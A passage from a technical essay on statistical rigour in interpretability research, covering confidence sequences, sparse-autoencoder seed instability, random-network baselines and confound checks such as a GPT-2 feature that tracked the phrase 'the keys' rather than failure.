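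If she fixes the number of prompts *n* in advance, the margin of error is the one Yan and colleagues give for a single concept, √( ln(2/δ) / 2*n* ), where δ is the permitted chance of error. To allow a check after every prompt, Asiaee replaces δ at the *n*-th check with 6δ/(π²*n*²). These error probabilities add up to at most δ, however long the experiment runs. With 2,000 prompts and δ = 0.05, allowing these checks widens the margin from 0.030 to 0.070.

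A second version gives much narrower intervals by treating the data as a series of bets. For each possible value of θ, an imaginary gambler starts with $1 and bets on whether the next score will be above or below that value. If the value is correct, the game is fair, and the chance that the gambler ever reaches $20 is at most 5%. The researcher rules out a value when its gambler reaches $20, and the remaining values form the interval. When the scores vary little, the gamblers for wrong values tend to reach $20 sooner, so the interval narrows faster.

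Asiaee tested both versions on GPT-2 small, using the same kind of sentence about two named people. Each restored set of 3 to 13 attention heads recovered an average of 96% to 97% of the lost preference. With 2,000 prompts, the margin was about 0.070 for the first version and about 0.005 for the betting version.

| Heads restored | Average recovery | Prompts needed to show at least 90% | Prompts needed to show at least 95% |
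|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.964 | 110 | 840 |
| 7 | 0.959 | 118 | 1,545 |
| 13 | 0.972 | 102 | 357 |

The prompt counts in the table are for the betting version. For the 13 heads, the first version needed 1,875 prompts to show at least 90% and couldn't show 95% within 2,000. In a separate test on an image classifier, Asiaee checked the interval after every ten samples and stopped as soon as it excluded a chosen value. Over 500 runs per configuration, the intervals contained the true value at least as often as their stated confidence level required.

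Confidence sequences don't remove the winner's curse by themselves. If the researcher measures *K* candidates and reports the best, the simplest correction is to use δ/*K* for each. Even with 24,576 candidates, this would widen the first version's margin at 2,000 prompts only from 0.070 to 0.086. Asiaee also suggests dropping candidates once they are clearly behind, or controlling the false discovery rate with a method that allows repeated checks. The 95% confidence level in the table applies to each set of heads separately.

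The method also lets her concentrate on interventions that seem likely to fail, provided she gives those results less weight so that the average still describes the original distribution. This didn't speed up the search for high scores. In one of Asiaee's comparisons, showing that a simplified network agreed with the original at least 90% of the time took a median of 1,217 samples with ordinary sampling and 3,800 with sampling guided by past failures.

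The guarantee covers only the stated prompts and interventions. One simplified image classifier agreed with the original 99% of the time when each internal unit had a 10% chance of having its value replaced with its value from another image. When that chance was 50%, agreement fell to 69%. The guarantee also requires the prompts to be drawn independently.

### Looking for the feature in another SAE

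A match can hold up on new prompts and still depend on the particular SAE. Training starts from random numbers set by a seed, and a different seed gives a different set of features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on one part of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed, and found that 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They conclude that an SAE's features are a useful way to divide up the activations rather than a complete list of the features the model truly uses.

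The features that don't recur seem to matter less. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) found that the stable features contribute most to reconstructing activations and predicting text, while the unstable ones mostly respond to rare surface details. But the unstable features lie in groups of directions that do recur. Each SAE appears to find the same small region of activation space and divide it differently, so a researcher whose winner is missing from a second SAE may still have found something real about that region.

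Features that point in similar directions may still affect the model's output differently. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained five SAEs in each of three settings, on two vision models. Li paired each of 128 features per SAE with the feature in every other SAE that pointed most nearly the same way, with no two features sharing a partner. Li then ablated each feature and its partner separately and compared how the model's output changed. A pair passed if the difference between the two changes was at most half the size of the change from ablating the first feature.

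| Model, layer and SAE size | Pairs that passed, of 2,560 | Features that passed in all four other SAEs, of 640 |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2, layer 6, 6,144 features | 304 (12%) | 50 (8%) |
| SigLIP, layer 11, 6,144 features | 1,057 (41%) | 211 (33%) |
| DINOv2, layer 11, 3,072 features | 1,790 (70%) | 368 (58%) |

To see how often pairs pass by chance, Li swapped partners among the features. None of the 4,608 swapped pairs passed, compared with 54, 230 and 356 of the 512 original pairs for the same features in the three settings. Li discloses adding this control after seeing the main results. Luck can't explain the matches, but a random partner is a weak comparison. It would be more informative to know how often a feature's second-closest partner passes.

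In layer 11 of DINOv2, 70% of pairs passed when the SAE had 3,072 features, but only 41% passed when it had 6,144. Larger SAEs have more specific features, which may be less likely to recur.

Li also tried to reproduce each ablation with a weighted combination of all the other SAE's features, but this rarely helped when the original partner was a poor match. This seems to conflict with *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, though two SAEs can share a group of directions and still activate them on different inputs. Li's result may also not apply to language models.

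A researcher checking her winner should use both a second SAE and fresh prompts, because if a feature matched failure by luck on the first 300 prompts, a near-copy in the second SAE will match those prompts by the same luck. If only one seed is available, she can try an SAE of another size for the same layer. If the match holds on fresh prompts but the second SAE has no similar feature, the association is real, though she should be wary of treating that exact feature as a natural unit of the model.

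### How stable is first place?

The bootstrap takes little compute and shows whether the winner only narrowly beat the other features. The researcher draws 300 prompts at random from her original 300, allowing repeats, scores every feature again on this sample and records the winner's new rank. After doing this a thousand times, she can report how often the winner came first and the range of its ranks.

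The bootstrap makes a lucky winner look more stable than it is because every resample comes from the prompts that made it lucky. Suppose all 24,576 features are independent and unrelated to failure. The original winner will come first in only about 5% of resamples, but its typical rank will be about 75th, compared with about 12,000th on fresh prompts. Its average correlation across the resamples will also stay near the inflated value of 0.24, so the bootstrap can't replace held-out data.

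If the winner has near-copies, it makes more sense to count how often any member of the group comes first.

When prompts share templates, a researcher should resample templates first and then prompts within each one, as Dahiya and Blondin did for their intervals. Their intervals are rough because they had only three templates in the released models, so one resample in nine contained the same template three times.

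## Running the same search on random models and random features

A match that passes a corrected threshold and holds up on fresh prompts is almost certainly not luck. It may still have nothing to do with what the model learned, because a prompt's words and length affect a network's activations even when its weights are random. To find out how much training contributed, a researcher can run the same search on a system that can't contain the learned mechanism. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* uses the term "computational null" for such a system.

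The test works like the one with shuffled labels, except that the researcher runs the whole search on random networks with the same architecture and compares the trained model's best score with the best score from each random network. The p-value formula is the same, so she needs at least 20 random networks to get below 0.05.

The labels still have to come from the trained model, since a random network would fail every arithmetic problem. If she is scanning SAE features, she also has to train a new SAE on each random network, because the original features describe a different activation space. Training SAEs for 20 random networks would take ten days on one GPU at 12 hours each, which is typical of one study described below. Scanning neurons, or random directions in stored activations, takes far less compute.

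### Choosing what to randomise

| Random part | What stays the same | What it means if the real system scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| All the model's weights | Architecture, prompts and labels | Training contributed to the match |
| All weights except the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens at the input) | The learned token vectors | Training contributed something beyond the token vectors |
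| The weights of one or a few layers | The rest of the trained model | The match depends on what those layers learned |
| A rotation of the activations | All distances and angles between activations | These neurons or features match better than other directions in the same space |
| The candidate directions | The trained model's activations | The features match better than an equally large set of random directions |
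| One part of an SAE, frozen while the rest trains | The trained model | Learning that part of the SAE improved the score |

Some controls are useless for some searches, such as rotated activations for a linear probe. The probe predicts a label from a weighted sum of activations, so rotating its weights to match gives the same predictions. With the usual squared penalty on the weights, probes trained on the real and rotated activations therefore always score the same. A rotation is more useful for a scan over single neurons.

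### Probing 100 random models

The simplest experiment in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* ran 300 sentences from IMDb film reviews through a BERT (an early Google language model) with random weights. It averaged each layer's activations over each sentence and took the directions along which these averages varied most. Some of these directions correlated with the reviews' sentiment at p < 0.05, but one in 20 would do so by luck. According to the paper, the correlations probably would not survive correction for the number of tests.

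A linear probe on the same random network also predicted sentiment better than chance on sentences it was not trained on. This result is harder to explain by luck. Even in a random BERT, a token normally has the same input vector every time it appears, so the average over a sentence depends on which words are in it, and words like "terrible" and "wonderful" are strong clues to whether a review is positive.

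The paper then compared trained models with 100 random ones on three tasks:

- **Sentiment.** With 1,000 review sentences, every layer of the trained BERT did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than the random networks. The advantage over random networks tended to grow in later layers, so a larger test might have detected it.
- **Parts of speech.** Only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than the random networks at identifying nouns, verbs and so on in 500 sentences. The other layers do contain this information, but much of it is already available from the tokens themselves.
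- **Places.** The probe predicted latitude and longitude from place names in Pythia-160M. The random networks kept the trained embeddings, which by themselves explained about 45% of the variation in location. After the random layers, this fell to about 38%. The trained model's last layers scored about 25 standard deviations above the random networks.

The paper describes the trained layers' improvement over the random baseline as slight, so it must amount to 25 standard deviations mainly because the random networks barely differ from one another. The random baseline is also too easy to beat. If the trained layers had left the embeddings unchanged, the model would still have scored 45% and beaten the random networks without computing anything about geography. To show that the layers add something, the trained model has to beat the embeddings as well.

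The search also covers layers. With 100 random models, the lowest possible p-value for any layer is 0.0099, which is too high to pass a Bonferroni correction for BERT's 12 layers. Comparing the trained model's best layer with the best layer of each random model would remove the need for this correction.

### Interpretable features in random transformers

SAE researchers often judge features by how well a language model can describe them. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether such scores can tell a trained model from a random one. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three random versions of each:

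- every weight matrix replaced with random numbers of the same mean and variance;
- the same, but with the trained embeddings (and the matching output weights) kept;
- the original model before any training.

As a control, they also ran the trained model with a fresh random vector in place of every token, so two occurrences of the same word got unrelated vectors.

Heap and colleagues sampled 100 features from each SAE. A language model wrote a description of each feature, then used it to judge whether the tokens marked in a set of passages were ones where the feature was active. In the largest Pythia model, scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, while the control scored near chance. In the smallest models, the random versions scored lower than the trained ones, and Heap and colleagues note that an earlier study of one-layer transformers found a clear difference between trained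 and random models.

One explanation is that text is already a mixture of a few ingredients out of many, and random layers preserve this. Suppose an activation is *x* = *Dz*, where *z* lists the strengths of thousands of possible ingredients, nearly all zero, and *D* contains a direction for each. Multiplying by a random matrix *W* gives

*Wx* = (*WD*)*z*.

The same few ingredients are present but in new directions, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Real networks also have nonlinear steps, but in small simulations the structure seemed to remain after those too. Random networks also appeared to make some inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving structure or adding sparsity matters more.

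Features from trained and random models did differ in how widely their activation was spread over different tokens. In trained models the spread increased in later layers, as one would expect if features become more abstract. In random models it tended to stay low, because many features responded to only one or a few tokens. A wide spread doesn't by itself show that a feature is meaningful, since the control's features were meaningless and had a wide spread too. But a feature that is easy to describe and also responds to many different tokens is harder to get from a random network.

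Heap and colleagues show that a high average interpretability score is poor evidence of learned computation, at least for Pythia. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained models than in random ones.

### Partly random SAEs

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) kept the trained model and randomised parts of the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which determines how active each feature is, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. They trained some SAEs with the decoder frozen at random values, others with the encoder frozen at random values, and others with a "soft-frozen" decoder, whose directions had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points.

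In the main comparison, partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on interpretability, against 0.90 for fully trained ones. They scored 0.69 against 0.72 on sparse probing, which here means predicting a concept, such as a person's profession, from the single best feature. On causal editing, they scored 0.73 against 0.72. That test measures whether an edit can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others, such as which language people speak there.

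No single random version did this well on everything. These are the results for one type of SAE on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, averaged over three seeds:

| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The headline result uses the best random version for each measure, which tends to inflate the random SAEs' scores (the winner's curse). Across all the layers, models and versions tested, the fully trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 comparisons on sparse probing and 20 of 30 on causal editing, even with only three seeds. If there were no real differences, about one or two of the 30 comparisons on each measure would be significant by luck.

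Some of the gaps between the headline scores could be noise. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, ran the benchmarks five times on a single SAE for the same layer of Gemma 2 2B. Two single runs had to differ by about 0.016 on interpretability, or 0.035 on sparse probing, before the difference was reliable. By that rough guide, the interpretability gap of 0.03 is probably real and the sparse probing gap of 0.03 could be noise. Causal editing scores agree closely across repeated runs on one SAE, but not across SAEs trained with different seeds. With three seeds each, the data can't rule out a true difference of about 0.1 in either direction.

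The partly random SAEs are also less random than they sound. A soft-frozen feature can turn up to 37 degrees from its starting direction, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.8. If it starts perpendicular to some useful direction, it can reach a cosine of 0.6 with it, whereas two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a cosine of about 0.02. The SAEs with frozen or soft-frozen decoders also still have trained encoders, which determine when each feature is active, and the interpretability score depends only on when the feature is active. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7.

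Still, the best feature of the frozen-encoder SAE predicted concepts with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Korznikov and colleagues attribute such results to the size of the dictionary, since some of 73,728 random features are bound to correlate with any concept. A random feature that happens to point in a useful direction will keep detecting the concept on new text, because its direction doesn't change. Since testing on held-out prompts can't expose this kind of luck, the researcher has to compare her feature with the best of an equally large set of random ones.

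Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the benchmarks, not of SAEs in general. In a separate experiment that supports this criticism, they built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others, and trained four types of SAE on them. All four explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, nearly all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43%.

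### Units that seem to count

Vision researchers had a similar dispute about units that respond to number. Nasr and colleagues reported that a network trained only to recognise objects contained units selective for the number of dots in an image. They tested 37,632 units on 336 images. A unit passed if its response varied significantly with the number of dots (p < 0.01) but not with the style of the image, such as the size and spacing of the dots. About 9.6% of units passed. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (Zhang and Wu, 2020) repeated the test on an untrained network, and 12.8% of units passed.

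Zhang and Wu's explanation, that there were too few images compared with the number of units, is probably wrong. Each unit has its own test, so if the responses were pure noise, about 1% of units would pass on average, however many units or images there were. Yet in the trained network, the share that passed fell from 9.6% with seven images per condition to about 2% with 20 and zero with 80.

The second requirement is a more likely cause. A unit that also responds slightly to dot size can pass when there are few images, because the test is too weak to detect that response, but it fails when there are more. So the units' responses to the images were probably real, but they weren't responses to number alone. In a network trained to count, 68% of units passed, and about 60% still passed with 100 images per condition.

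Jang, Kim and colleagues (2020) also found number-selective units in an untrained network, which they made by shuffling the filter weights in each layer of AlexNet. In *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks*, they treat this as a discovery that might help explain why newborn animals have a sense of number, whereas Zhang and Wu treat nearly the same observation as proof that the method is flawed. A match in a random network shows that training isn't needed to produce it, but doesn't settle whether the match is spurious.

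Counting matches can also miss differences between those in a trained network and those in an untrained one. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network* reports that number-selective units in an untrained network mostly preferred the smallest or largest numbers in the range, and that their average responses were more variable than in the trained network.

### Information that was already in the input

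The main objection to random baselines is that a random network passes on information from its input. If so, a match found in a random network can be real, and finding one is not a good reason to dismiss a similar feature in a trained model.

Saliency maps are meant to highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network's answer. To test them, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, randomised the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. Maps from guided backpropagation, a popular method, hardly changed even when all the weights were random. They resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. Maps from a simpler method, based on plain gradients, did change.

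Yona and Greenfeld (2021) replied in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that the images may explain why maps of trained and random networks look alike. If a picture contains only a handwritten digit, a good map of a trained network should highlight the digit, and a map of a random network may too. They therefore paired photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to classify only one of the two. Guided backpropagation then highlighted only the espresso in the trained network, but both objects in a random one. So the method was sensitive to training, though the original images made this hard to detect.

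The same seems to be true of text. If matches in random networks come from the tokens, replacing the tokens with noise should remove them. Heap and colleagues did this in a network with trained weights, and interpretability fell almost to chance. Feeding the same noise to a random network would be a cleaner test. The low spread of the random networks' features over tokens also fits this explanation.

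The objection is therefore largely right, but the comparison is still useful, although what it measures changes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that random networks contain real information and recommends reporting how far the trained model exceeds them.

It helps to choose prompts whose words don't give away the answer. For example, "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" contain the same words. A probe on the average of their token vectors can't tell which name came first, so a network has to use word order to distinguish them. A random transformer may still carry some information about order, so the researcher should still run the baseline.

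### What a tie means for a particular feature

Suppose the best feature for predicting arithmetic failures has a correlation of 0.45 on fresh prompts, and the best features from 20 random networks typically reach 0.44 on the same prompts. The researcher can't cite this correlation as evidence that the model learned to recognise problems it will fail, because something simple in the text, such as its length or a few particular words, predicts failure about as well.

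She can still say that the feature predicts failure, although a word count might predict it with less computation. The tie also doesn't show that the feature has no effect on the model's answers. A trained model may well use information that was available in the input, and only an intervention can test whether it does.

If an SAE feature scores no better than random directions in the trained model's own activations, the model may still have learned the relevant information. The result only undermines the claim that this SAE feature is a special unit.

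A tie between averages is much weaker evidence against a particular feature. Heap and colleagues scored 100 features per SAE, and Korznikov and colleagues scored 200. A trained and a random system could have the same average even if the trained one contained a few hundred remarkable features with no counterpart in the random one. To test one feature, a researcher has to compare its score with the best score from each random system.

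A tie between a trained network and a random one also means little when the task is too easy. If one word reveals the label in 99% of prompts, a random network will score almost perfectly, so a trained network can hardly do better.

If the feature matches failure clearly better than the best feature from any random network, training contributed to the match. But trained models also represent topic, style and difficulty better than random ones do, so the feature could be tracking any of these instead of failure.

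## Ruling out a real association with the wrong thing

A feature that matches failure on fresh prompts and beats every random network may still be responding to a confound, such as a word that the failed prompts share.

### A feature for "the keys"

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's audit of GPT-2 small is a good example because they corrected properly for chance and then published the checks that overturned their first interpretation. GPT-2 had to name the person who receives an object, and it failed on 61 of the 300 prompts. After Holm's correction, 146 of the 24,576 features differed significantly between failures and successes.

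The strongest match was feature 17,491. Its average activation was 10.28 on failures and 0.18 on successes, a difference of 2.93 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Its public description was about cryptographic keys. In some prompts the object was "the keys", so a possible explanation was that GPT-2 processed the word in its encryption sense and that this disrupted its choice of name. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi say they initially wrote down this explanation.

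The feature was active on exactly the 45 prompts that contained "the keys". GPT-2 failed 42 of these (93%), compared with 19 of the other 255 (7.5%), so the feature was associated with failure because it tracked the phrase. It was active on all three successes with the keys and inactive on all 19 failures with other objects.

We can check this by treating the phrase itself as a candidate, scored 1 for every prompt that contains "the keys" and 0 for every other prompt. Its *d* is 2.91, which would rank it second, between the top two features at 2.93 and 2.90. The feature predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.839, and a text search for the phrase gives 0.838.

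Their other checks support the same conclusion. If the feature were causing the failures, ablating it should have raised accuracy on the 45 prompts. Instead, accuracy fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two. They also regenerated the prompts with four other random seeds. GPT-2 still failed at least 75% of the prompts with the keys every time, but feature 17,491 ranked first only with the original seed. The features that ranked first with the other seeds had originally ranked second, third and fifth. With a different seed, the researchers would have read a different description and might have explained the failures differently.

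Without the 45 prompts, only five features passed Holm's correction, and the largest *d* was 1.40. The drop from 146 to five somewhat exaggerates the role of the keys, because with only 19 failures left, a feature needed roughly twice as large a difference to pass. At a failure rate of 7.5%, collecting 61 failures again would take about 820 prompts without the keys.

The phrase itself seems to make GPT-2 fail, since the prompt generator picked objects at random. It's unclear why, but the scoring may be responsible. A prompt counted as failed unless the first word GPT-2 wrote was the right name. "The keys to" is often followed by "the car" or "the house", so GPT-2 may have written "the" rather than the wrong name. Comparing the logits of the two names would show whether GPT-2 ranked the wrong one higher.

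### Eight objects instead of 300 prompts

For a claim about why GPT-2 fails, the independent units are the eight objects, just as the templates were the independent units in the shuffling example. A feature chosen in advance that is active for exactly one object will match the hardest object by chance one time in eight.

The scan weakens the evidence further. If the SAE has at least one feature for each object, some feature will match the hardest one. The high score then shows only that one object was much harder than the others, which a table of failure rates would have shown without an SAE. The four extra seeds don't help, because they reused the same eight objects.

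Testing more objects would make a lucky match less likely. Suppose there were 40 objects and GPT-2 failed on five of them. There are 658,008 ways to choose five objects from 40, so if each of the 24,576 features were active for a random five, the chance that any of them matched the failures perfectly would be less than 4%. But real features group objects by meaning. If the five hard objects were all small metal things, a feature for metal could match them and still have nothing to do with failure.

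### Does an SAE have a feature for every word?

Few of the sparse autoencoder (SAE) features in GPT-2 small respond to just one word. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) counted them in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?* Their main definition requires that at least 12 of a feature's 20 strongest tokens are forms of the same whole word, and that the strongest activation is well above the second strongest. Only 364 of the 294,912 features across the model's 12 layers met this definition, and about 91% of those were in the first layer. Looser thresholds that also admit word fragments gave 7,171, still far fewer than the roughly 50,000 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary.

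A feature can also cause this problem if it responds to many words in general but to only one of the words in the researcher's prompts. Feature 17,491 apparently responds to encryption in general, but in 300 sentences about drinks, books and flowers it works as a detector for "keys". The narrower the prompts, the more features will act like single-word features. If one of the names in the audit had been unusually hard, a feature for that name could have come first.

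### Good reasoning or finished answers?

Sometimes the confound is the form of the text. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) looked for features of good reasoning. They took 1,000 high-reward and 1,000 low-reward answers from reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained using a numerical reward for each answer. They then trained an SAE on the activations of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B as it processed these answers. A small set of features clearly separated the two groups.

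The groups also differed in simpler ways. A boxed final answer appeared in 99% of the high-reward answers and 69% of the low-reward ones. All the high-reward answers closed their reasoning section properly, compared with 83% of the low-reward ones. The median length was 1,211 words for high-reward answers and 453 for low-reward ones. A classifier using only these three properties reached an AUROC of 0.70. Another using only counts of words and short phrases reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out answers.

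Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the features mostly track whether an answer is complete. Completeness is probably part of what they track, but the evidence doesn't show how large a part. The figure of 0.70 is uncertain by about 0.20. Also, the word-counting classifier still scored 0.83 after removing words related to the final answer and its structure, so the two groups must differ in other vocabulary too.

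The word-counting classifier is a useful check because the researcher doesn't have to guess the confound in advance. It can't follow an argument, so if it predicts the label about as well as a feature does, the feature's score is not evidence that the feature tracks reasoning.

### Testing "reasoning features"

Researchers often look for reasoning features by comparing step-by-step solutions with ordinary text and keeping the features whose activations differ most. But these solutions also use words like "wait", "let" and "therefore" more often. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether such features respond to the reasoning or to the words.

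They begin with a mathematical reason to expect the words to win. Suppose the activation on a passage of reasoning is

*h* = *a* **v** + *b* **g**,

where **v** is the direction of a recurring cue such as "wait". The second part, **g**, is everything else about the reasoning. It differs from passage to passage and spreads over many directions perpendicular to **v**. A common way to train SAEs adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the feature activations. In this simple setting, the penalty shrinks every coefficient by λ/2 and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that.

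The cue has one large coefficient, which stays nonzero. The rest of the reasoning has many small coefficients, most of which become zero. For example, if *a* and *b* are both 1, **g** spreads over 100 directions and λ/2 is 0.2, the SAE keeps 64% of the cue's squared length and only about 1% of the rest. This explains how an SAE could favour cue words, but it assumes that reasoning looks like random variation. Real reasoning may have a few stable directions, which an SAE could keep.

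For the experiments, Ma and colleagues define a genuine reasoning feature by three requirements:

1. It is reliably active on text that involves reasoning and much less active on other text.
2. It does not become active on other text just because that text contains phrases typical of reasoning.
3. It stays active when someone rewords the reasoning without changing its logic.

They tested 22 configurations, which differed in the model, layer, dataset or ranking method. In each, they took up to 100 top features, ranked by effect size in all but two configurations. For each feature, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into 64-token passages of web text. They tried eight ways of doing this, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage, and compared 500 altered passages with 500 unaltered ones. The inserted words activated 45%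 to 90% of the features in the 14 main configurations, and 43% to 96% across all 22.

These percentages include small effects, because a feature counted if the most effective of the eight ways of altering a passage raised its activation by at least 0.2 standard deviations. At that size, an altered passage scores higher than an unaltered one only about 56% of the time. If we count only large effects, of at least 0.8 standard deviations, the range falls to 23% to 66% in the main configurations and 1% to 8% in two older Gemma 2 models. Some of the increase may also come from disrupting the text, since the altered passages were compared with untouched ones and not with passages containing random words. Even so, about 44% of the features in the main configurations showed a large effect, which is too many to trust this method of finding reasoning features.

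### Counterexamples written by a language model

Some features barely responded to the inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each configuration and gave Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model, the tokens and passages that activated each feature most strongly. Gemini guessed what each feature responds to, then tried to show that the feature doesn't respond to reasoning. It wrote passages that fitted its guess but contained no reasoning, and it paraphrased the reasoning passages that had activated the feature most.

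A passage without reasoning counted as a counterexample if it activated the feature at more than half its maximum on reasoning text. A paraphrase counted if the feature's activation on it fell below a twentieth of that maximum. Gemini had up to ten rounds, with five attempts of each kind per round, and could stop once it had three counterexamples of each kind.

None of the 248 features from the main configurations or the 126 from the others qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. One of them was strongly active on a description of someone filtering a colony's water supply and inspecting its storage tanks. The description contained no reasoning but many words like "first", "next", "effectively" and "thoroughly". The same feature was inactive on a plainly worded solution to a subtraction problem about stickers.

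### Is the definition too strict?

Three counterexamples of each kind show that a feature can be wrong, but not how often it is wrong on ordinary text. Rejecting a feature on this basis is like saying that a smoke alarm doesn't detect smoke because steam can also set it off. It would help to run the same procedure on features whose meaning nobody disputes, such as one for French text. If those features failed too, the result for reasoning would mean much less.

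Some of the counterexamples are also debatable. Gemini's passages "without reasoning" include someone working out which board goes at the bottom of a bookshelf and someone checking whether a car's tyres need air. Many people would call that reasoning. Some of the paraphrases lose the reasoning they were supposed to keep, such as one that turns a plan for answering a question about AI ethics into a statement that biased data is a risk. Others are convincing. In one, 17 candies are still divided between two children, giving eight each with one left over, yet the feature is inactive.

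Another objection is that reasoning and its format may not be separable inside the model. If the same features support both, no feature could meet the second and third requirements. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing features important for reasoning also severely damaged the model's ability to produce formal output. This is weak evidence, because suppressing any important feature may disrupt output in general.

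We can judge the definition more directly by looking for a feature that comes closer to meeting it. In *Beyond Token Scale*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on activations averaged over 32 to 512 tokens instead of on single tokens. A language model wrote passages showing five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (abandoning a plan that isn't working). It then rewrote each test passage twice, once with the reasoning but without cue words such as "wait", and once with cue words but without the reasoning.

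The best feature from one of the new SAEs detected 66% of the passages that backtracked without cue words, while features from two ordinary SAEs detected under 5%. Wang and colleagues had set the cutoffs so that each feature would be active on at most 5% of unrelated documents, so the ordinary features may have detected backtracking no more often than they gave false alarms.

The comparison favours the new SAEs because the removed cues included words that had strongly activated the ordinary SAEs. The new features were also far from perfect. For three versions of a related SAE, the rate of detecting reasoning without cues and the rate of ignoring cues without reasoning averaged 59% to 64%. A feature that is never active would average 50%.

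The definition is demanding, but a feature could probably come close to meeting it. It seems right for the claim that a feature represents reasoning, but it is too strict for deciding whether a feature is useful or carries any information about reasoning. Ma and colleagues accept that a feature could respond to both cues and reasoning, or that information about reasoning could be spread over many features. I think the two rates that Wang and colleagues measured are more informative than a label of "genuine" or "not genuine", because they show how often the feature fails to respond to reasoning and how often it responds to cue words without reasoning.

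### One neuron with several apparent meanings

A match can also depend on the dataset. Researchers at Google gave an early example in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021). They read the sentences that most activated a neuron in BERT's last layer. Among Quora questions, these sentences were about the meaning of songs. Among Wikipedia passages, they described historical events and began with dates. In novels, they described characters taking objects out of pockets and briefcases. Anyone who had looked at only one dataset would have been confident in a wrong interpretation of the neuron.

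Other neurons also had different patterns in different datasets, with an average of 2.5 patterns per neuron across four datasets. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set contained the sentences that activated a neuron most strongly or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets from neurons and in only 14% of the random sets. Sets from random directions in activation space had patterns 82% of the time, about as often as sets from neurons.

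Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute this to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar content lie close together, and each dataset occupies its own region, so the most extreme sentences from one dataset in any direction are likely to be neighbours and to have something in common. Some of the people judging the sentences also found nearly three times as many patterns per set as others did.

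The team checked whether each of 915 common tokens became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation increased. Within any one dataset, 23% to 30% of neuron-token pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though that is still far more than chance would produce. Testing only one dataset would have overstated the number of general associations more than tenfold.

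The reasoning features have a similar problem. In six configurations, Ma and colleagues compared the 100 best features from a set of mathematics problems with the 100 best from a set of general questions. The two lists shared between 11 and 32 features. Near-ties between features probably explain some of the difference, but many of the top features evidently depended on what the reasoning was about.

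### Checking a match for confounds

The researcher should first write down her claim, because it determines which changes the feature should survive. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a feature for a grammatical distinction, which should survive a change of words, whereas a feature for a particular word need not. In the GPT-2 audit, "the keys" is a confound if the claim is that the feature detects failure, but it is the finding if the claim is that some objects make GPT-2 fail.

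She can then work through these checks:

1. Match the contrast sets. Each failed prompt should have a successful partner with the same template, a similar length and as many of the same words as possible. In the GPT-2 task, she could keep the names and change only the object. She should then train a word-counting classifier on the matched prompts. If it can still predict failure, the sets still differ in their wording.

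2. Insert the cue. She adds the feature's strongest words to prompts that the model answers correctly, and adds random words to copies of the same prompts for comparison. If only the feature's own words activate it and the model still answers correctly, the feature is responding to the words.

3. Paraphrase the cue away. She rewords the failed prompts without the feature's strongest words and runs the model again, because the new wording may change whether it fails. A feature that tracks failure should stay active on the prompts that still fail. It helps to have someone else check that the paraphrases ask the same question.

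4. Stratify. She divides the prompts by the suspected confound, compares failures with successes inside each group, and averages the differences. Shuffling labels within the groups gives a p-value. Each group needs enough of both outcomes, and the 45 prompts with "the keys" included only three successes. Stratifying also can't remove a confound that she never recorded.

5. Change the dataset. The new prompts should come from a different source and cover different topics, because new prompts from the same templates will usually contain the same confounds. If the feature still matches failure, any remaining confound must be common to both datasets.

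## Testing the match by intervening on the model

A feature can match failure on fresh prompts, beat every random network and survive every check for confounds, and the model may still make no use of it. To find out, the researcher has to intervene, and there are three common ways to do so:

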